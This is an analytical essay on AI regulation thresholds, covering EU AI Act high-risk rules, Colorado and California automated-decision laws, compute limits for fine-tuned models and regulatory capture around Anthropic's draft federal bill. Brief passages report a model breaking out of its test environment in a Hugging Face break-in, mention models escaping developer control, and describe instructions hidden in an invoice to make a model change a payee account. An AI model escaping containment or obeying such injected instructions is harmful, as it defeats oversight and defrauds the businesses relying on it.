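User numbers are a good measure of exposure. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice in one conversation out of 100,000, and each user has ten conversations a month, then 185.6 million users would receive about 18,600 pieces of bad advice every month. With 100,000 users, the total would be ten. A large audience is therefore a sensible reason to require risk assessments, even when the model isn't especially capable.

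The user count depends partly on how a company measures it. Companies report their own figures, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing the methods. Zalando, an online fashion retailer, reports 74.5 million users for its whole shop, well above the threshold, but 26.8 million for content from third parties, well below it. LinkedIn lists 45.2 million active users who log in and 132.5 million visits from people who don't.

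A monthly user count also gives the same weight to a person who asks one question and a person who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day. A companion app with 2 million devoted users could do more harm to mental health than a search tool with 50 million occasional users. The app would be far below the DSA's threshold, but SB 243 would cover it if it had users in California.

A service can lose its designation when its audience shrinks. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a pornography site, in May 2025 after its users fell below 45 million, and the extra duties stopped applying four months later. Lifting the duties is reasonable if the danger comes from the size of the audience, but a model that can help someone attack a computer network is no less dangerous when it has fewer users.

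Even if every approved security firm used GPT-6 Cyber daily, it would have a tiny fraction of 45 million users. The small biology model might have a few hundred, all scientists. The unreleased model involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had no public users.

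## Deciding when an enterprise tool is left out

A business tool built on a frontier model usually has far too few users to trigger the Digital Services Act's heaviest duties, and the firm that sells it hasn't trained a model that a frontier law would cover. Legislators mostly intend to leave such tools out. The argument for doing so has four premises, all of which are true of a tool that sorts invoices.

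An enterprise agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a company's tasks with little supervision, is a harder test. A logistics company might give one access to its email, payment system and servers so the agent can settle suppliers' complaints overnight.

### The case for leaving business tools out

Supporters of the exclusion first argue that a business tool adds no dangerous ability to the model. The invoice tool sends Astra a document with instructions and gets back a category. If Astra can help somebody write malicious software, it could do so before the invoice firm existed, and people can reach that ability more directly through ChatGPT. The agent, however, gains abilities from its access. A model on its own can only write the command that would wipe a server, but an agent with an administrator's password can run it. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 needed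 a network connection as well as skill.

The next premise is that the model's developer is better placed to test it. If 5,000 firms build tools on Astra, one good test by OpenAI for knowledge of biological weapons can replace 5,000 worse ones by firms that can't see the model's weights. But OpenAI doesn't know which passwords the logistics company has given its agent. Only the company, or the firm that sold it the agent, can find out whether the agent would pay a forged invoice. The premise therefore supports dividing the testing between OpenAI and these firms, but not skipping the firms' share.

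A narrow task can also limit the harm a tool does, but not always. If the invoice tool can only choose among twelve labels, the worst it can do is choose the wrong one. The applicant-ranking tool only puts a list in order, yet its mistakes can keep people from getting jobs. A tool's permissions can also be wider than its task. If the invoice tool can release payments, a fraudster could hide instructions in an invoice to make the model change the account number.

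EU legislators made a similar distinction in the Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 package of amendments to the AI Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that AI used solely for purposes such as service efficiency or convenience no longer counts as a safety component of a regulated product. The exclusion doesn't apply if a failure would endanger people's health or safety.

The last premise is about cost. If compliance cost each of those 5,000 firms €40,000, they would spend €200 million in total, much of it on describing the same model. A European Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many businesses in the EU don't develop general-purpose models, so a rule that treated them as developers would cover a very large number of firms. The premise is weaker for a product with many clients. If a firm sold its agent to 2,000 companies, €40,000 of testing would cost €20 per client.

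Cost arguments have already changed the law in Colorado, which passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, a law firm's commentary, reports that many in the technology industry had expected companies to avoid doing business in the state because of the original law's requirements. The new law drops the duty to carry out impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The EU has kept its duties but made them cheaper for smaller firms. Since the Omnibus, companies with fewer than 750 employees can use simplified documents and face lower maximum fines if their turnover or balance sheet is also below a set limit.

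The four premises justify exempting the agent's seller from testing it for knowledge of biological weapons, but they don't justify leaving its passwords and payment limits unchecked. Maldonado argues for limiting frontier laws to exceptional risks and addressing discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data through separate laws on how people use AI. Whether that division works depends on what the separate laws cover.

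### Invoices and job applicants under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has strict rules for "high-risk" systems, whatever model they run on. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its provider intends it for one of the uses listed in Annex III. The provider of a business tool is normally the firm that sells it, even if OpenAI supplies the model.

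Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and lists specific uses in each. The list is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published this draft for comment on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline for the final version, and even the final version won't bind the courts.

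Sorting a company's invoices isn't on the list, so the invoice tool isn't high-risk. It doesn't need an exception, and its seller doesn't have to register it.

New features could change that. If the tool began to predict which customers would fail to pay, it would come close to credit scoring, which Annex III covers for natural persons but not for companies. Freelancers are hard to place because the draft counts sole traders as natural persons, but it also describes a credit score for the owner of an unincorporated business that falls outside the rule because it uses only business data. A feature that looked for money laundering would be less likely to bring the tool under the rules. The draft says an accounting firm doing this is meeting its own legal duty rather than acting for the police, so its system doesn't fall under law enforcement.

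The applicant-ranking tool is high-risk because Annex III lists systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The draft gives the example of a tool that presents recruiters with the "top 5 candidates". The seller can't avoid this classification by having a recruiter approve each decision, because human oversight is one of the duties that come with a high-risk system.

Article 6(3) of the Act contains four exceptions for tools that are on the list but don't materially influence a decision. A tool can qualify in any of these ways:

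- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in it.
- It detects departures from earlier decisions, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, and leaves the review to a person.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing the files.

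The European Commission reads these exceptions narrowly. A program that files visa documents into fixed folders can qualify as procedural, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" can't, because those labels are value judgements. A tool that recommends what to do in a particular case does more than prepare for an assessment.

The four exceptions don't apply to a tool on the list if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but ranking applicants by how well they are likely to do a job almost certainly is. A tool that ranks applicants this way would therefore remain high-risk even if one of the exceptions seemed to fit.

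The draft's examples show how finely the Commission would divide recruitment software:

| What the tool does | On the Annex III list? | Exception | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements | No | Not needed | No |
| Writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications | Yes | Narrow procedural task | No |
| Converts applications to one format and sorts degrees into standard categories | Yes | Preparatory task | No |
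| Works out which qualifications a job needs, then writes the description | Yes | None | Yes |
| Compares hiring decisions with earlier ones and evaluates the recruiters | Yes | None, because it profiles the recruiters | Yes |
| Ranks applicants | Yes | None | Yes |

Sellers decide for themselves whether an exception applies. Letting companies make that decision led many to ignore New York's AI rule. The EU has some protection against this. A seller that claims an exception has to record its reasons before the tool goes on sale and enter the tool in an EU database, where clients can look it up. Authorities can ask for the record, reclassify the tool and fine a seller that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

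Splitting a tool into parts doesn't exempt it either. If one program extracts skills from applications, another compares them with the job and a third sorts the results, the Commission would classify all three as one system. It would also treat an agent's linked actions as one system if together they serve a listed purpose.

The EU's rules on uses close the gap for the ranking tool but mostly not for the logistics company's agent, because settling suppliers' complaints isn't a listed purpose. The agent could empty a bank account or shut down a warehouse, but it would probably not be high-risk unless the company also used it for something on the list, such as choosing staff. An agent that helped to run an electricity network might be high-risk, since Annex III includes critical infrastructure.

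### General chatbots used for a listed purpose

A recruiter could ask ChatGPT to rank applicants instead of using a specialized tool. Whether this makes ChatGPT high-risk depends on how OpenAI presents it. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider describes a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses are part of its intended purpose. The European Commission adds that banning a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or sales material promote it.

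If OpenAI did exclude such uses clearly and consistently, the responsibility could move to the employer, because Article 25 gives a provider's duties to anyone who changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk. The same rule could apply to the invoice firm's clients. If a client wrote new instructions for the tool and used it to sort job applications, the client would be responsible for a high-risk system, even though it had bought the tool as accounting software.

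### Dates after the Omnibus

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Annex III duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the stated reason was that technical standards and the bodies that assess products weren't ready.

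Orrick says that an applicant-ranking tool on the market before 2 December 2027 will be subject to the duties only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are modified. Sellers therefore have an incentive to launch early and change little. It is unclear how long that would work, because replacing the underlying model might well count as a substantial modification, and firms that rent a model don't control how long its developer keeps it available.

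Even the invoice firm and its clients already have one duty under the Act, because providers and deployers of AI systems at every risk level must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Until July they had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, which was harder to prove.

The Omnibus also changed who supervises some tools. If OpenAI sold its own applicant-ranking tool based on Astra, only the Commission's AI Office would supervise it, because OpenAI would have made both the model and the tool. If a small firm paid for access to Astra and sold a nearly identical tool, a national authority would normally supervise it.

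### Automated decisions in Colorado, California and Illinois

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaces the Colorado AI Act, covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences certain decisions about people. These decisions concern education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

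The size of the model doesn't matter. The technology doesn't have to be AI in the usual sense. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that a program could qualify just by checking whether an answer falls within an acceptable range. A ten-line script that rejects applicants with less than five years' experience could trigger duties in Colorado that an invoice tool running on Astra doesn't.

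Under the Colorado law, a tool materially influences a decision if its output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people. The applicant-ranking tool clearly meets this test. An employer that uses it must tell applicants beforehand. If the employer rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The seller must give the employer documents on the tool's intended uses, training data and known limits. An employer that builds a tool purely for its own use doesn't have the seller's duties, but it still has an employer's duties to applicants.

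An ordinary invoice sorter should fall outside the Colorado law because it makes no decision about anyone's job or loan, and the law excludes narrow procedural tasks that don't influence such decisions. The law would probably apply to the same software if a health insurer used it to read medical bills and recommend which claims to refuse, since Colorado lists the handling of insurance claims among the covered decisions. The EU might treat the insurer's tool more leniently, because the Annex III entry on life and health insurance covers risk assessment and pricing, not claims handling.

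The rules on automated decisions under California's consumer privacy law don't cover systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Colorado has no such general exclusion, but ZwillGen thinks companies there might still argue that a tool has no material influence if a person checks every output against the underlying information and decides independently. In the EU, as the ranking tool shows, human review doesn't take a tool off the list.

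Human review can defeat the purpose of a tool that ranks people. Suppose an employer gets 400 applications and a recruiter takes five minutes to read each one. Reading them all takes about 33 hours, while reading the top 20 takes less than two. If the recruiter stops at 20, nobody has reviewed how the tool ranked the other 380 applicants, and the employer would struggle to call the review meaningful. Reading all 400 gives the employer a good case for excluding the tool in California but saves no reading time. An exclusion for human review makes more sense for tools that advise on a few difficult cases than for tools that shorten a long list.

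Illinois put its rule in its Human Rights Act, an anti-discrimination law, so an employer could give every notice that Colorado requires and still violate the Illinois rule if its tool's rankings discriminated. Maldonado groups the Illinois rule with the Colorado and California rules because all three apply based on how people use a system. None of them depends on how much compute went into the model, so the ranking tool would still be covered if it ran on a smaller one.

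### The bank's fine-tuned model

Unlike the two software firms, the bank in the fifth test case has trained a model, if only a little. Under the Commission's one-third rule, this fine-tuning makes the bank a provider of a general-purpose model in the EU only if it used more than a third of the original training compute.

Suppose the original model has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The bank fine-tunes it on 1 billion tokens from its own records. The usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives:

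- original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations
- a third of the original: 2.1 × 10^24 operations
- the bank's fine-tuning: 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10^20 operations

The bank has used one five-thousandth of the compute that would make it a provider. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the compute for its fine-tuning cost about $300, and reaching the limit would cost about $1.5 million. The bank would also need 5 trillion tokens of data, which no bank's own records are likely to supply.

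If the bank doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, Freshfields says a substitute limit applies: a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. This model is below 10^25, so unless the Commission has designated it as having systemic risk, the substitute limit is about 3.3 × 10^22. The bank's fine-tuning still uses only about 1/80 of that. But the substitute is 63 times lower than the limit based on the original compute, and a more ambitious firm could exceed it by fine-tuning on 80 billion tokens. Such a firm would do well to find out the number of parameters and training tokens so that it can estimate the original compute itself.

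Going over the limit has few consequences for most models, because the European Commission would require the new provider to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the model has systemic risk, the new provider would have to meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI).

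According to Freshfields, the underlying question is whether a modification has significantly changed what the model can do or the risk it poses, and compute is a poor indicator of that.

A bank can also take on a model developer's duties without training the model itself. PPC Land reports that the original developer normally keeps these duties unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. If a developer's licence prohibits using the model there, a firm that builds it into a product for the EU market anyway could become responsible for those duties.

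Whether the bank's use is high-risk is a separate question. Answering staff questions about internal procedures isn't on the Annex III list of high-risk uses. If the bank used the same model to score people applying for loans, the system would be high-risk, and the bank would have a provider's duties because it developed the system for its own use. A system that scored only companies wouldn't be on the list, even if an owner's personal finances backed the loan. In Colorado, personal lending is a covered decision, but a lender doesn't have to send applicants separate notices if the ones it already sends under federal credit law contain the same information.

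### Whether SB 53 could reach the bank

California's SB 53 has no one-third rule, and its wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers firms that adapt a frontier model. Suppose the bank fine-tunes an open-weight model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under the statute, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, a model's compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On a broad reading, the bank's version starts at 2 × 10^26 operations, so the bank would have trained a frontier model however little fine-tuning it did. If its revenue were more than $500 million, it would also have the heavier set of duties.

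The definition of a frontier developer makes this broad reading hard to defend. It covers someone who has trained a frontier model, but only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. The other company used the 2 × 10^26 operations, and the bank used a tiny fraction of that. The broad reading would also make every firm that fine-tuned such a model a frontier developer, which the legislature is very unlikely to have wanted from a law aimed at a few large laboratories.

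But the narrower reading has a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and releases the weights, and a second company uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning to make it better at hacking. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. But neither company has used 10^26 operations, so there may be no frontier developer for the duties to apply to. In the EU, the second company would also stay below the one-third limit, which is 3 × 10^25 here. The first company would at least have had systemic-risk duties for the original model, because that model's training had passed 10^25 operations.

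Both companies could belong to the same group. SB 53 combines the revenue of affiliates but has no such provision for their compute. A court might refuse to let a parent company split a training run between two subsidiaries. The legislature could remove the doubt by adding affiliates to the definition.

### Duties that arrive by contract

A law can affect firms outside its scope through their suppliers. The federal draft of June 2026 would have placed no direct duties on companies that only use AI, but Mondaq expected developers' obligations to reach those companies through contracts, terms of use and the demands of sophisticated business partners.

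The EU makes part of this exchange compulsory. The developer of a general-purpose model has to give firms that build on it information about the model's intended tasks, technical requirements and training data. The applicant-ranking firm will need this information to meet its own duties for high-risk systems. The bank may receive much less, since developers of free, open-source models don't have to supply this information unless the model poses systemic risk. A firm that chooses an open-weight model for more control may therefore have to do more of the testing itself.

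In Colorado, the seller of a ranking tool has to tell employers about any update likely to affect the results. If OpenAI changed Astra without warning, the seller might not know it had anything to report. Colorado's law often wouldn't require OpenAI to tell the seller, because it doesn't treat a supplier as a developer if someone built the supplier's component into a covered tool without the supplier's knowledge. The seller would have to secure advance notice by contract, and a small firm can't dictate terms to OpenAI.

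The Colorado law also gives developers a reason to restrict what their customers do. It leaves out general chat technology if nobody markets or configures it for the covered decisions and its use policy forbids them. A developer that added this ban to all its terms would protect itself, but could cut the ranking firm off from the model even in states without such a law. The invoice firm could keep using the model, but might have to sign a longer contract and answer its clients' questions about a model it can't inspect. Its legal exemption would then save it less than it appears to. The firm would still avoid the developer's statutory duties, even if its clients helped bring the model above the 10,000 business users that count towards designation in the EU.

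If the logistics company's agent sends a supplier's money to the wrong account, contracts do little for the supplier, because it has no agreement with OpenAI or with the firm that sold the agent. The supplier can complain to the logistics company or sue under general law, but usually only after the loss.

### Questions to ask, in order

1. Has the firm trained or modified a model? If so, it should compare its own compute with a third of the original's in the EU, and with 10^26 operations in California.
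2. If it only builds on someone else's model, has the developer excluded the EU? The firm could inherit the model's duties by selling there.
3. Does the tool influence a decision about a person in an area that the law lists, such as employment or credit? If not, go to question 6.
4. Does the tool score, rank or otherwise evaluate that person? If so, the EU's exceptions are almost certainly unavailable, and Colorado's law probably applies.
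5. If it doesn't, which exception fits, and has the seller recorded its reasons?
6. What can the tool do without a person's approval, and who has tested it with those permissions? The laws on frontier models and on listed uses may not require an answer, but an exclusion is hard to justify without one.
7. What do the contracts with the model's developer and the firm's own clients require?

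## Checking a threshold for capture and overreach

Companies just above a threshold pay for compliance and companies just below it don't, so both have a reason to lobby over where it is set. If the resulting rule serves the regulated firms, or some of them, against the public interest, economists call it regulatory capture. In the best-known account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out the regulation they get, often because it protects them from new competitors.

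One of Stigler's examples was a numerical threshold, the weight limit that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their freight, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Stigler found higher limits in states where farmers had more trucks, and in states where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, a market in which trucks hardly competed. States with better roads also had higher limits, which makes practical sense. Lobbying and engineering probably both influenced the limits.

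Overreach, or covering firms and systems that don't pose the risk, is a different fault, because it can happen without anyone lobbying for it.

### Two ways to favour a leading company

A leading AI company can gain from a low threshold, because a start-up that has to produce the same reports and audits must pay for them out of far less revenue. But the leader can also gain from a high threshold or a narrow definition that exempts the company or something risky it does. For instance, SB 53's loss-of-control category leaves out break-ins that harm only computers, no matter how large the company responsible is.

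In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic had been the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly before it passed. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple rules with thresholds protecting start-ups could benefit the whole industry.

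Anthropic's support for SB 53 doesn't settle whether the bill's threshold reflects capture. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it argued that without such a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programmes. It later described the law as formalising practices that responsible developers already followed. These are respectable public reasons, but they also fit self-interest. A company that already publishes safety plans loses little when the law requires them, and its competitors can no longer save money by skipping them.

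Changes in the proposed thresholds are better evidence of who benefits. In July 2025 Anthropic suggested covering developers with $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. By June 2026 it had raised its proposed revenue threshold to $500 million. California's legislators had raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 by the same amount before passing it, to address opposition to the bill. A developer earning $300 million would have had duties under Anthropic's 2025 proposal but might have none under the 2026 version. A company trying to burden its smaller rivals would have lowered the threshold.

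California's legislators also dropped SB 53's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which spared the largest developers, including Anthropic, a recurring cost. The bill's history therefore gives more reason to worry that leading companies will avoid duties than that those duties will crush start-ups.

### Interviews and lobbying records

Researchers have little systematic evidence on capture in AI policy. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers discuss, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned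 how companies control information.

Seventeen interviews can show how capture might work, but not how often it happens. The researchers counted how many experts mentioned each channel, which doesn't measure how much any channel changed a law. Their main worry, weak regulation, is nearly the opposite of Sacks's.

Documents can show what a company asked for. In June 2023 TIME published *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, based on papers obtained from the European Commission. In one, sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 wasn't high-risk in itself. The European Parliament's later text set separate rules for models and didn't automatically treat such systems as high-risk. Meanwhile, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for AI regulation.

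The documents show that OpenAI asked for a narrower rule, but other technology companies wanted much the same thing, so OpenAI's request may not be why the rule was narrowed. OpenAI also had a reasonable argument, because classifying GPT-3 as high-risk in every product would have covered the invoice tool as well as the one that ranks job applicants.

OpenAI's more recent positions are just as hard to interpret. It supports H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which would probably put the heaviest duties on OpenAI and a few competitors but would also block some state rules. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed Illinois's SB 315, while a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* took the endorsements as a sign that the two companies didn't expect compliance to be burdensome, even though the bill requires outside audits.

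PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic and several safety organisations supported the Massachusetts bill, while OpenAI objected to its AI provisions and suggested a requirement more like the one in Illinois. We can't tell from OpenAI's letters alone whether it prefers the Illinois approach because it thinks the approach is better or because it would be cheaper for the company.

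Spending figures have the same weakness. They show how much companies care about the outcome, but not whether the companies changed any particular threshold. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Opponents of regulation have spent heavily too. In October 2025, Gizmodo cited a Wall Street Journal report that Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into new political groups promoting AI.

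Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that nobody can judge regulation without looking at its contents. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he said his company tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier developers. In October 2026 Anthropic unintentionally gave outsiders a chance to check this claim.

### Which companies Anthropic's draft would cover

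On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft federal safety bill. Developers covered by the draft would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would review them regularly.

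The next day Sacks objected to the draft in a post, which 24/7 Wall St. quoted in part in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He asked whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. He thought some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. If compute were the only test, Sacks would have a strong case. But the policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June has two tests, and a developer must meet both:

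- it develops models that require more than 10^25 training operations;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Baker Botts attributes the money test to the framework and doesn't say whether the draft repeats it. Anthropic's statements suggest that it does. A spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Alex Bores, a critic of the draft who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, also said that it closely matched the framework. However, a summary can omit or misdescribe a condition, so only the draft's definition of a covered developer can confirm whether the bill includes the test.

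The money test makes a large difference to some companies and none to others:

| Invented company | Compute test alone | Compute and money tests |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a model of 1.5 × 10^25 operations, $10 million in AI revenue and $40 million in research spending | Covered | Not covered |
| Software firm with a model of 1.2 × 10^25 operations, $600 million in AI revenue and $200 million in research spending | Covered | Covered |
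| Laboratory with a model of 2 × 10^26 operations, no revenue and $1.5 billion in research spending | Covered | Covered |
| Firm with $5 billion in AI revenue from products built on rented models | Not covered | Not covered |

If the draft includes the money test, Sacks's warning about start-ups is mostly wrong. Newcomer, a technology industry publication, also wrote that the framework wouldn't cover "mom-and-pop" model companies. The word "eventually" in Sacks's post doesn't change this, because a start-up would be able to afford the paperwork by the time it was covered. One with $50 million in AI revenue that tripled its sales every year would pass the revenue threshold in the third year, with $1.35 billion.

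Sacks has a stronger case about the software firm, which earns most of its money from products built on other companies' models and trained its own fairly small model for about $8 million. It meets the revenue test because its products are popular, even though its model is far from the frontier. More companies will be in this position as computing gets cheaper and more models exceed 10^25. Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 would exempt them, but it would also exempt a rich developer that had found a way to train a dangerous model with less compute.

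One advantage of joining the two money tests with "or" is that a company that spends $1.5 billion a year on research, like the laboratory, can't avoid the duties by delaying its first sale. It could under H.R. 9925, which requires both revenue and spending.

### The complaint that the draft is too weak

Sacks thought the draft covered too many companies, but other critics thought it was too lenient with those it did cover. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, collected their objections in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He described the draft as similar to the FRONTIER Act but with stronger transparency rules, weaker enforcement and a broader override of state laws.

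The sharpest dispute is over when the government could block a model. According to Baker Botts, the model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

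Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, argued that these conditions could leave the public less protected than it is now. The department would have to show in detail that nothing else could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would have to consider the harm to the developer. States would also lose some of their power to suspend dangerous models. Calvin thinks the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law.

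Anthropic had a direct interest in this part of the draft. In June 2026 the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as CNA reported. A requirement to go to court first would make such action harder, whether or not officials had a good reason for it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He said that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit these powers if they didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly.

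The draft also seems to leave out one of the four areas of risk in Anthropic's own June framework, automated research and development that could speed up or worsen the other three. Baker Botts's description of the blocking power mentions only biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from control. If that description is complete, a company's rapid automation of its own research would not itself be a ground for intervention, though a court could still act if the research led to one of those dangers. A definition this narrow can benefit a leading developer even when the rule covers that developer by name.

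Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted and answered point by point. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the framework for a few congressional offices, and said it didn't contain everything Anthropic wants in law. On blocking models, he accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said Anthropic had taken its risk threshold from California law and that the national figure probably needed another look. He also said the draft left export controls and other national security powers in place.

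Cimino also pointed to two changes Anthropic made to the draft after the summer's incidents. A court could halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model, which Mowshowitz called a big improvement. Developers would also have to report a model that broke out of its test environment and gained access to outside systems. If the draft requires this, Mowshowitz was wrong to say that an incident like the Hugging Face break-in wouldn't trigger anything in it. He may still be right that the government couldn't block the model afterwards unless it could show that something much worse was about to happen.

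Anthropic has more trouble answering the criticism about state laws. Its framework says Congress shouldn't override them without a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Bores argued that the draft is weaker than both the framework and some existing state laws, so by Anthropic's own standard the draft shouldn't override any state laws. Cimino promised to revise this part, and particularly wanted to make clear that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

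Sacks and Calvin could both be right, because they are criticising different thresholds. Sacks objects to the threshold that decides which companies have duties, and Calvin to the one that decides when officials can stop a model. A bill with a low threshold for paperwork and a high one for intervention would suit an incumbent well, since many of its rivals would have new costs and the government could rarely stop a model. If the draft includes the money test, it has only the high threshold for intervention, and the argument that it amounts to capture rests on what it would let Anthropic do rather than what it would cost start-ups.

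### What compliance costs a small company and a large one

Fixed costs are the usual reason that a rule favours large companies. Suppose a set of duties costs every covered developer $2 million a year, and each company keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit. Both figures are invented.

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 200% |
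| $500 million | 0.4% | 4% |
| $5 billion | 0.04% | 0.4% |

The duties would cost the smallest company twice its profit, while the largest would barely notice. With a revenue threshold of $500 million, the smallest would pay nothing, and a company just above the threshold would pay 0.4 per cent of its revenue. At this price, the threshold spares small companies without giving larger ones much reason to avoid crossing it. If the duties cost $50 million, perhaps because developers had to rebuild their security, a company just above the threshold would pay 10 per cent of its revenue and might delay a product or split its business to stay below.

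A start-up may be funded by investors rather than revenue, so it also makes sense to compare the same $2 million with the cost of computing. It would add 29 per cent to the $7 million cost for a model with 10^25 operations, but only 3 per cent to the $70 million cost for one with 10^26. Sacks's question about the compute threshold therefore has some force even for a company with no revenue.

Published estimates of the cost of complying with frontier laws are hard to find, but the cost of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses led to a well-known dispute. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated that a company would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting up a quality management system and about €71,000 a year maintaining it. Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, used these figures to argue that a business with €10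 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product and lose 40 per cent of its profit. His employer, the Center for Data Innovation, generally argues for lighter regulation of technology.

Researchers who worked on the Commission study replied that a company would have to pay the full amount only if it had no quality system already. So the two sides disagreed more about how many companies would pay the full amount than about the amount itself. A legislator can't use either estimate to work out what a frontier law would cost, because the EU's figures concern products such as the applicant-ranking tool, while a frontier developer has to test for dangerous abilities and protect its model's weights from theft.

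A legislator can get better figures by asking covered companies what they already spend on these tasks and counting only what the law would add. The added cost of publishing a safety plan may be close to zero for Anthropic, while a new competitor would have to hire people to write one.

### Too few qualified auditors

Requirements for outside review can keep out competitors in a way that doesn't appear in a cost estimate. Anthropic concedes in its framework that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", but would still give developers only six months after a law passed to find an evaluator. It suggests a ban on releasing further covered models as one penalty for developers that fail to complete a review.

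Suppose 12 developers each need a review every year, but qualified evaluators can carry out only eight. The largest developers can book early and pay more. The other four have to wait, hire an evaluator whom the regulator might reject, or risk losing permission to release anything new. The shortage would hold them back even if every threshold in the law was reasonable and nobody had meant to exclude them.

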